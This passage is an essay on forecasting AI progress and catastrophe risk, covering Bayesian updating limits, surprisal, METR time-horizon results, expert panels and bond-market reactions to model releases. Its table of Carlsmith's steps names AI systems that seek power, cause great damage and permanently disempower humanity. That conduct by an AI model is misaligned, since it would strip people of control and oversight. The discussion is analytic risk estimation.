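If people tend to move towards what they think is true, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried. Carlsmith compares her to a scientist who doesn't believe in God. Each day that God doesn't appear in a tower of flames, the scientist should become very slightly more confident in her disbelief, and she can predict that she will. A sceptic about AI risk should likewise expect to see evidence that would reassure her, such as a long stall in AI progress or better methods for understanding what happens inside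 models. Carlsmith considers it a red flag if she keeps getting more worried instead.

He then describes an exception that he got from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. But there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign after the first mile, and your credence will then rise to 10%. So you expect to become more afraid, even though you are 92% sure that you will survive.

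This happens because you learn whether there is a waterfall before you learn how big it is. If you could hear its size from a mile away, you would have an 8% chance of becoming certain that you will die and a 92% chance of becoming certain that you will survive, so you would probably get good news. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, but catastrophe unlikely even if it arrives, is like the person who learns about the waterfall before its size, provided that little can be known in advance about whether the AI will be safe. Carlsmith thinks there will be some clues, but he leaves open how early they will come. In any case, the predictable rise in your probability of death on the river is only two percentage points.

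### Carlsmith's 5% and 65%

Carlsmith's own estimates had the same structure as the river. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He divided the path from such systems to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The summary *AI probability trees* lists these probabilities. Multiplying them gives 5.1%, and dividing out each step in turn gives the credence he should have had once he knew that it had happened:

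| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Implied credence in catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 9.9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that only look safe | 40% | 25% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 95% |
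| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

If any step failed, his credence in this kind of catastrophe would drop to zero. By his own numbers, there was a 52% chance that the first two steps would hold and his credence would nearly double. There was then a 60% chance that the third would fail and his credence would fall to zero. Real evidence would not arrive so neatly, because nobody learns on a particular day how hard it is to make AI safe.

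*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* estimated a 5% chance of such a disaster by 2070. One reader objected that this meant being about 95% confident that it wouldn't happen, which seemed far too confident. Soon after releasing the report, Carlsmith himself had doubts about a narrower figure, the roughly 92% confidence in safety that his numbers implied once the systems existed. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate of the overall risk was now above 10%. If he still gave the systems a 65% chance of arriving, that implies a risk above 15% once they exist.

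His 2021 figures were consistent with each other, so he could not have learned from the averaging rule alone that 5% was too low. The rule required him to accept the 92% or change another figure. Anyone who thinks that only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe can make the same check by dividing their credence in catastrophe by their credence that the AI will exist, then asking whether they would be content with the result on the day the AI arrived.

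### Rising danger and rising credence

AI systems may well be more dangerous in five years than they are today, but a forecaster who believes this need not expect to be more worried then, because her current level of worry may already account for the later danger.

The *hazard* is the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard of catastrophe is 1% a year for the next 25 years and zero after that. The total risk is

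1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

After ten years without a catastrophe, 15 years of risk remain, and the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Her credence has fallen even though the risk in each year has stayed the same, and she could have predicted the fall. In the first year, there is a 99% chance that her credence drops by 0.8 points and a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens, which would raise it by 78 points if anyone survived to update.

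Suppose instead that the hazard will be 0.5% a year for five years and then 2% a year for ten. Her credence today that the catastrophe will happen before the period ends is 20%. After five safe years it has fallen to 18%, even though the yearly hazard is about to quadruple. She knew about the increase from the start, so when it comes she learns only that she has survived until then.

Forecasters can miss this if they always give the risk for "the next five years". In this example, that figure rises from 2.5% to 9.6%, and the forecaster could have predicted the rise exactly. The rise doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because the two figures cover different periods and the principle applies to a fixed claim, such as catastrophe before a given date.

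If she is unsure how large the hazard is, she also learns something about it from safe years, though usually not much. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new weapon that Ukraine's allies send carries a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin will launch a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds between the two should still give the first theory 48.5% after three new weapons and no launch. Similarly, if the forecaster starts out thinking that the hazard from AI is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, ten safe years would lower her probability that it is 2% to 45%, and her estimate of the next year's hazard would fall only from 1% to 0.9%.

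Advanced AI differs from a scheduled rise in hazard if she does not know whether it will arrive. Suppose she thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and that catastrophe has a 20% chance if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Her credence in catastrophe is then 10%, rising to 20% if the AI arrives and falling to zero if 2050 comes without it. She should not move to 20% in advance, because she does not yet know which will happen.

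Before 2050, her credence will usually change by less than this. A release that raised her credence in arrival from 50% to 75%, but gave no evidence about safety, would raise her credence in catastrophe from 10% to 15%. If the AI arrives, her credence in catastrophe will be 20%, and there will be an 80% chance that she eventually learns it did not cause one, which would take her credence to zero. So when she is most worried, she should think she will probably become less worried later.

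## Why well-calibrated updates are often small

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the claims she gives 10% come true about 10% of the time, and the same holds for her other credences. Suppose she is well calibrated and gives 1% to each of a thousand claims, so that about ten of them are true. As evidence comes in, some of the claims will rise to 10%. If she is still well calibrated then, about a tenth of those claims must be true. Since only about ten of the thousand are true, at most about a hundred can ever reach 10%.

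The averaging rule gives the same limit for a single claim. Let *p* be her credence now. Imagine that she writes down her credence the first time it reaches *x* times *p*, or when the question resolves if it never gets that high. The expected value of the number she writes down is *p*. That number is at least *xp* if her credence gets there and never less than zero otherwise, so

P(credence ever reaches *x* times its present value) ≤ 1/*x*

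Someone who assigns a 1% probability to catastrophe should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. The same limit applies to someone at 99%, because she assigns a 1% probability to there being no catastrophe. She should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 90% and a 2% chance of ever dropping to 50%.

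For very low credences the limit is severe. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. At that credence, the chance of ever reaching 1% is at most one in 50,000. If an impressive enough model would take a person from Thorstad's figure to 1%, that person must now think it almost impossible that anyone will build such a model. (Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that it makes sense to estimate this risk at all.)

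The limit still leaves room for some large changes. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* came just over a year after the same writer had published a figure of 3.38% (P(doom) is slang for a person's credence in catastrophe). A perfectly consistent person who starts at 3.38% has at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%, which is low but not astonishing. People who do reach it would also have more reason than the others to write an article about the change.

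### A budget for movement

The 1/*x* limit hardly restricts someone at 50%, whose credence cannot do more than double anyway. Another limit works for every starting point, and it covers all her changes of mind together. Call two successive changes in her credence d₁ and d₂. The square of the total change is

(d₁ + d₂)² = d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

Whatever the first change was, the second is zero on average, so the last term is also zero on average. The same is true of any number of changes, which means that the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected square of the total change. Once the question resolves, the total is easy to work out. Her credence has gone up by 1 − *p* (which has probability *p*) or down by *p* (which has probability 1 − *p*). Therefore

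expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is 10%, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.09. If thirty equally informative releases settled the question, each would reduce the variance by 0.003 on average, and a typical move would be the square root of that, about 5.5 percentage points. But thirty releases are unlikely to settle it. If together they removed a tenth of the variance, each would reduce it by 0.0003 on average, and a typical move would be about 1.7 points.

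"A tenth of the uncertainty" means a tenth of p(1 − p), the measure Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They prove that over any period the expected sum of squared changes in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and they use this to test whether people's beliefs move too much. The forecaster at 20% who was waiting for a benchmark score would move to 8%, 18% or 36% after a low, middling or high score. Her average squared change is 0.0102, which equals the average fall in her uncertainty, from 0.16 to 0.1498. So a test that could nearly double her credence removes, on average, only about 6% of her uncertainty.

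The squared changes in a well-calibrated forecast add up to its initial uncertainty only on average, so a forecaster can exceed that total without having made a mistake. If she moves from 10% to 50%, her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and she should then expect more movement than she did at the start. The movement can also come all at once. If a single announcement will settle the question, a 10% forecast has a 90% chance of falling 10 points and a 10% chance of rising 90 points, which gives an expected squared change of 0.09.

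*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses the same arithmetic to argue that people should move more often. From 50% the budget is 0.25, and a one-point step uses up 0.0001, so there should be about 2,500 such steps before the question resolves. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five a week. The post's practical estimate is lower, because some events are much more informative than others, but it still suggests that an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. This assumes evidence about the outcome arrives fairly steadily. Someone who thinks little can be learned about safety until very powerful systems exist should expect her credence to barely change for years.

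Large moves every month are harder to defend. A forecaster at 10% who expected to move ten points each month would expect to eliminate all her uncertainty, measured as variance, in nine months. That makes sense only if she expects to know the answer by then.

### Swinging back and forth

Repeated swings between the same two credences should be rare. Suppose a forecaster at 20% wonders how likely she is to rise to 30%, fall back to 20%, and do this ten times. The chance of ever rising from 20% to 30% is at most two thirds. When she falls from 30% to 20%, her credence that the claim is false rises from 70% to 80%, and the chance of that is at most seven eighths. A full cycle therefore has a probability of at most 7/12, and ten cycles have a probability of at most

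(7/12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0046

which is under half a percent. If she looks back over a year and finds that she has made ten such swings, she may have had a very unusual year, but it is more likely that she was reacting to things that carried no information.

Carlsmith reports that his worry about AI, like many people's, rises and falls from day to day. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so the probability they give depends on which part they are thinking about. If that is right, the swings are not responses to news. A forecaster who knows that her estimate is 20% on some days and 30% on others would do better to average her estimates over a few weeks than to report today's.

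### When a large update is right

Large updates need surprising evidence. When an event E happens, a forecaster's credence in a claim H becomes P(H and E)/P(E), which cannot be more than P(H)/P(E). Carlsmith's ticket seller gave an 80% chance to a scary smart GPT-6, so its arrival can multiply the ticket seller's credence in any claim by at most 1.25. The speed-up at Anthropic had a probability of 4% in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, so it could multiply a credence by as much as 25.

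An unlikely observation justifies a large update only if its likelihood ratio is also large. A company is very unlikely to announce its next model at exactly 10:07 in the morning, but this is just as unlikely whether or not AI is about to automate research, so it would be no reason to update. A forecaster needs a ratio of 9 to go from 10% to 50%, and a ratio of 99 to go from 1% to 50%. The employee's leak about secretly automated research had a ratio of 20, but the forecaster had given it less than a 0.3% chance of appearing that month.

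A large change can also correct an old mistake. By the 1/*x* limit, Carlsmith's move from 5% to above 10% should have had less than an even chance of ever happening. He allows that his first figure may have been wrong, in which case it was best to admit the error and move straight to the right number. The limits apply to people whose credences were consistent to begin with, and they give no reason to keep a number that someone now thinks they reached badly.

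### Alexander's case against dramatic events

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* that people should update very little on most shocking news. His main example is whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. Someone who thinks the chance of a lab-leak pandemic is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade has an overall estimate of about 21% for the next decade. Learning that COVID was a lab leak would raise that estimate to 27.5%, and learning that it was not would lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%, so Alexander concludes that the answer should make little difference to policy.

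He says the same about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Analysts could have estimated from the record of smaller attacks that an enormous one would come perhaps every fifty years, and prepared for it. They would then have had little to change when it came.

Updating too hard on single events can also send people from one extreme to the other. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which suffered a scandal when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Critics told its members to denounce a deceptive chief executive even before they had proof, and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its own chief executive, people were told the opposite, that they shouldn't accuse an executive without proof and that strong boards were dangerous.

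His lab-leak figures are small partly because the two theories he chose give fairly similar estimates. If the estimates were 33% and 1%, a confirmed leak would raise the overall estimate from 17% to 32%. The argument also works best when events are independent and the underlying rate stays the same. A successful terrorist attack may inspire imitators, and the security measures that follow may stop them. Attacks continued at about the old rate after 2001, but the rate might have changed if governments had not reacted.

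Alexander lists several exceptions. A dramatic event may reveal a flaw in someone's whole model, or may be something they had thought nearly impossible. He also accepts that such events help people act together even when insiders learn little from them, as the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein did for campaigners against sexual abuse. *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist* replies that the origin of COVID matters greatly, because people ought to know whether researchers caused deaths worldwide. This is a fair point about responsibility, which Alexander's calculation leaves out, but it doesn't affect his estimate of the risk of another pandemic. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* agreed with the general argument but called part of it a strawman of the criticisms the movement had faced.

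Alexander's advice suits people who have already worked out how often they expect something to happen. A forecaster who expects an alarming AI incident every year or so can treat the next one as roughly what she predicted. Many people have never made such a forecast, and an incident may prompt them to make one. They may then rightly change their minds a lot.

### Small steps and stubbornness

Small updates can add up to a large change of mind. Thirty independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would take a forecaster from 10% to 96% in steps of no more than five percentage points. The budget also implies that she has reacted too little if the evidence has removed much of the uncertainty but her credence has hardly moved.

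There is good evidence that accurate forecasters make small updates, and that this is not stubbornness. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who had forecast political and economic events in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Half of the 481 questions stayed open for 81 days or less. The forecasters worked alone and could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and checked whether these predicted accuracy on the other half.

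They scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), with 0.5 for always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question. They also divided the forecasters at the median by how often they updated and by how far they moved:

| Updating habit | Average error score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 |

The average update was 20 points. It was 11 points among "superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, who then worked in teams. They made about five forecasts per question, while the others made two.

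Atanasov and colleagues looked separately at people who re-entered their previous forecast unchanged, a more direct sign of stubbornness. These people tended to be less accurate and were no more likely than others to make small updates. People who made small updates did better mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but improved as the questions went on.

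A forecaster cannot become accurate just by shrinking her updates. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the errors grew by up to 4%. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger reduced the errors by about 0.3%, and 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger updates. An hour of training helped much more. The researchers taught a randomly chosen half of the participants to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources. These participants were not told to make small updates, but their updates were 12% smaller than the other participants', and their accuracy was 8% to 10% better.

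Political news usually arrives gradually, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where single results carry a lot of information, as in clinical drug trials. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores may be more like forecasting a drug trial, since one release can settle much of the question. Estimating the probability of catastrophe is more like forecasting politics, because most releases provide little evidence about it. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to change a benchmark forecast a lot and a credence in catastrophe only a little on the same day.

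## Measuring how surprising a release was

To know how much a release should surprise her, a forecaster needs a probability she wrote down beforehand. Once she knows the result, she can easily persuade herself that she expected it. When METR's report on Anthropic shocked many people in November 2026, thezvi asked what they had expected such a report to say. He meant it as a reproach, but it is the right question, and it applies to him too. He said the report did not surprise him, but nobody can check that unless he had put a probability on it in advance.

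A forecast range needs a probability attached before we can use it to measure surprise. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project read METR's report as showing a speedup of 1.7 times, far above that range. How surprised Greenblatt should be depends on whether he had given a 30% or a 1% chance to a result outside his range.

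### Surprisal and percentiles

The *surprisal* of a result is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A result with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit, so a 25% result has 2 bits and a 1% result has 6.6. Five heads in a row from a fair coin has a surprisal of 5 bits.

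When a forecast is about a number, the surprisal depends on how precisely someone describes the result, because a time horizon of "about 12 hours" is far more probable than one of 12 hours and 4 minutes. The outcome's *percentile*, which is the probability the forecast gave to that value or anything lower, avoids this problem. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one outcome in ten lands above her 90th percentile and one in ten below her 10th. An outcome at her 96th percentile had a 4% chance of being that high or higher, a surprisal of 4.6 bits.

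Counting the probability a forecast gave to every result at or above the actual one can make a bad forecast look good. Someone who expected AI to speed up research tenfold gave nearly 100% to "at least 1.7 times", but should still be surprised by a result of 1.7. A fair comparison of two forecasts uses the probability each gave to the same narrow range around the result.

Surprisal also doesn't show which hypothesis a result supports. For that, you need the surprisal under each one:

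log₂(likelihood ratio) = surprisal under the rival − surprisal under the hypothesis

Suppose a company's new model is much better than the last at chemistry and worse at coding. A forecaster thinks this result had a 3% chance if AI is speeding up its own development and a 6% chance if it isn't. The result is surprising either way, at 5.1 bits and 4.1 bits respectively. But it is one bit more surprising if AI is speeding up its own development, so it halves her odds that AI is doing so. If she noticed only that the result was surprising, she might update in the wrong direction.

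### The AI Futures Project's 4%

On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which gives forecasts from a model of how automating AI research changes the rate of AI progress. They had just added two ways for the model to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

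A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. The two new methods and the older one based on time horizons gave similar dates, which the forecasters said made them somewhat more confident.

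The forecast that failed was about a different quantity, the effect of AI on the overall pace of progress. Making engineers 1.7 times as productive speeds up overall progress by much less than a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times in November, which is a surprisal of at least 4.6 bits. The surprisal should have been higher under the other two forecasters' versions.

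The figure of 1.7 fits METR's estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's headline figure was 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that this "surprises our model", and they suspected the model was wrong. They could instead have concluded that METR was wrong, or that the model was sound and something unlikely had happened. A hypothetical example shows why they suspected the model, leaving aside the chance that METR was wrong. Say a speed-up this large had a 30% chance of happening if the model badly underestimated such speed-ups, and a 4% chance otherwise. If they had thought there was a 20% chance that the model badly underestimated them, the report would have raised that to 65%.

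The forecasters made the update in two ways. First, they kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Bayes' rule prescribes this update if the model is right, but the forecast then depends on a small set of futures, whose assumptions the forecasters had thought unlikely three months earlier.

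They also looked for mistakes in the model itself, but reached no firm conclusions. One obvious candidate is a change made the year before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point.

The 4.6 bits measure the surprise relative to what the group believed in August, but relevant news had come out since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and Infobae notes that the card for Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7 times. These figures include acceleration from all causes. If those cards should already have raised Kokotajlo's 4% to 16%, the remaining surprise was only 2.6 bits. A forecaster who updates her probabilities once a quarter may experience a single large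 surprise from news that a weekly updater would have absorbed gradually.

### Expert panels and what happened next

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The increase from 1.5 hours was already most of what the experts had expected by December.

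Later results suggest that the panel's medians were much too low. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the length of task the best models can finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it passed 3.5 hours within three weeks and will be close to 14 hours by the end of the year. But METR has since changed its set of tasks, so the two measurements may not be fully comparable.

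A forecaster's median gives little information about how surprised she should be by a result. If her median was 3.4 hours, she gave a 50% chance to anything higher, so a result above it carries one bit of surprise by this measure, whether it was 4 hours or 14. Her 90th percentile would be more informative.

The experts' answers looked odd even before any results came in. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 doublings, which would have happened by September 2027 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Medians from separate questions don't have to be exactly consistent, but these imply a severe slowdown. Some experts may have expected one, while others may never have compared their two answers.

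In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters 172 questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, a surprisal of 5.4 bits, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%, or 3.5 bits (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

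Both groups did badly on this question, but the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. If someone had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better, and treated each group's forecast as the probability of the outcome if that group was right about AI progress, they should have become 79% confident that the experts understood it better. One question can't settle which group does, and people who followed AI closely may have given a higher probability simply because they were more excited about it.

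### Ajeya Cotra's revision

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explained in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) why she now expected more than 100 hours.

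Twelve hours was below her forecast for December, so it did not directly contradict that forecast, but it surprised her by coming so early. Her median implied a doubling about every six months, which would have put the horizon at roughly seven hours when Opus 4.6 appeared. After the new result, her old forecast required only one more doubling in ten months.

The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She gave more weight to the individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Given very precise instructions, AI agents had also built programs that would have taken a person weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler.

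By November, her revision looked like an overcorrection. Faisal reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, METR's usual headline figure, it matches her original 80th percentile and is well below 100 hours. If growth continued, the horizon would be about 50 hours at the end of December, making her January median too low by one doubling and her revised figure too high by at least one doubling. This comparison is also rough because the set of tasks is new, and Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure horizons that long.

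Her credence that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 hardly changed. She had given it 10% in January, and other forecasters then told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, 10% seemed about right to her again. She thought full automation would also need research judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than people, so a surprise in coding was weaker evidence about full automation.

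### Bond prices as running forecasts

Few people publish a new forecast every day, but financial markets provide something similar. Prices already reflect what investors expect, so a release should move them only if investors learn something new from it.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined yields on US government bonds, the annual returns from buying a bond at its current price and holding it until it is repaid. They looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because share prices also depend on particular companies' future profits. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls began before the release dates, perhaps because some outsiders had tried the models early.

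To judge whether this was luck, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also divided the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of the release. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would have had a 0.7% chance of appearing in the 15 trading days on either side of a release. In a second test, which shifted the whole series of yields in time, the chance was 3%. With 30 days on either side, the figures rose to 4% and 12%.

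An average fall around releases need not violate conservation of expected evidence, which says that investors should not expect prices to move in one direction. Nobody knows exactly when releases will come, so their arrival is itself news, and small rises on the days without one could balance the falls. The thirty releases may also have happened to bring more good news about AI progress than investors expected. On another Metaculus question, whether AI would reach human level before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 releases and by 0.5 points even around the 13 disappointing ones.

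It is harder to tell what investors concluded. In standard economic theory, faster growth and a higher risk of extinction each raise yields, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be richer or to die. A fall in yields therefore suggests the opposite. In the study's simplest model, each release led investors to lower either their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible. AI might instead enrich people who save most of their money, and their demand for safe bonds would push yields down. So the bond market gives some evidence that releases surprised investors, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether they became more or less afraid of AI.

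Later data have supported the pattern so far. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, from 2025, covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 version adds releases from 2025, when yields again fell around the releases that brought Metaculus dates forward, though the estimate for that year alone is imprecise. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

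### Surprises picked from many results

Andrews and Farboodi tested many bonds, which made it more likely that at least one would move sharply by chance. For ten-year Treasuries alone, a fall in yields as large as the one they found across all 30 releases would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time. After they allowed for all the bonds they had tested, the probability of a result this extreme rose to 3.9%.

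People who follow AI rarely make this correction. Suppose 50 independent results come out in a month, and for each one a perfectly calibrated forecaster had named a score with a 4% chance of being reached. There is an 87% chance that at least one result will reach its score. If people share only that result on social media, those who see it may conclude that AI progress has sped up, even though the results as a whole match her forecasts. The same caution applies to the Olympiad forecast. If the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to outcomes in 40 of their 172 questions, about one of those 40 outcomes should have happened even if their forecasts were well calibrated.

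The under-4% forecast is less vulnerable to this than a random benchmark score, because AI's effect on the pace of AI research is central to the group's model. But other results had pointed the other way. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was going 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario. In November, METR's report put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's figures for real research tasks inside the company. From June to October, the length of task that its agents could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would have predicted. Naam is also choosing among results, and his measure covers messier work than METR's, so both could be right.

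The remedy is to score every forecast, including the ones nobody talks about. If a forecaster gives 4% to each of 25 results, she should expect one to happen. That one has a surprisal of 4.6 bits, and the 24 that do not happen add about 0.06 bits each, for an expected total of about 6 bits. If three happen, the total is about 15 bits, and she has reason to suspect her forecasts, provided the results are independent.

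Repeated surprises matter for the same reason. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes how the models Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 did better than its author expected. The author did not update much on this alone, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 also beat the author's expectations, which the earlier models had already raised, and this helped persuade the author to make a larger update.

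## From a headline score to evidence about capability

When a model scores well above a forecast, usually part of the gap arises because the model is more capable than expected, and part is error in the score. The forecaster should therefore move their estimate of the model's capability only part of the way towards the reported score.

### How far to move

Suppose she expects a new model to have a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, and METR then measures 16 hours. Time horizons grow by doubling, so doublings are the easiest unit to use. The measurement is one doubling above her forecast. She thinks the standard deviation (σ, the typical size of an error) is one doubling for her forecasts and 0.7 doublings for METR's measurements.

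She will move some share *w* of the way from the forecast to the measurement. The error in her new estimate will be (1 − *w*) times the forecast's error plus *w* times the measurement's error. If the two errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the expected square of her error is

(1 − w)² × σ²(forecast) + w² × σ²(measurement)

which is smallest when

w = σ²(forecast) / (σ²(forecast) + σ²(measurement))

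Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both errors follow a bell curve. Here *w* is 1/1.49, or 0.67, so she raises her estimate by 0.67 of a doubling, from 8 hours to 8 × 2^0.67, or about 12.7 hours. Statisticians call this partial adjustment *shrinkage*. If METR had measured 4 hours, she would have lowered her estimate only to 5.0 hours, so shrinkage would have left it above the score.

Before METR reports, she expects the measurement to match her forecast on average, so her expected update is zero however noisy the test is. Noise makes her updates smaller. It also makes a high score less surprising, because she gave a 16% chance to a true horizon of 16 hours or more but a 21% chance to a measured horizon that long.

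Noise also weakens the evidence a measurement gives for one hypothesis over another. If one hypothesis predicts a true horizon of 16 hours and another predicts 8, a measurement of 16 hours with an error of 0.7 doublings favours the first by a likelihood ratio of 2.8. With an error of 2.5 doublings, the ratio would be only 1.08.

METR's published ranges give a rough value for the measurement error, because a 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If that range is a 95% interval, the error is 0.57 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies an error of 0.93 doublings. Our forecaster should move 76% of the way towards the first result but only 54% towards the second.

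If she thinks a test tends to err in one direction, she should correct the score for that before she shrinks it, and add her uncertainty about the correction to the measurement error. Say she thinks the 16 hours is too high by half a doubling, give or take another half. The corrected score is 11.3 hours, and her estimate is 9.8 hours. If she instead thinks the test understates capability by a full doubling, with the same uncertainty, the corrected score is 32 hours and her estimate is nearly 18 hours, above the score METR published. She therefore needs to know which kinds of error make scores too high and which make them too low.

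### Contaminated and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, had both kinds of error. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 and gives its reasons for abandoning it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

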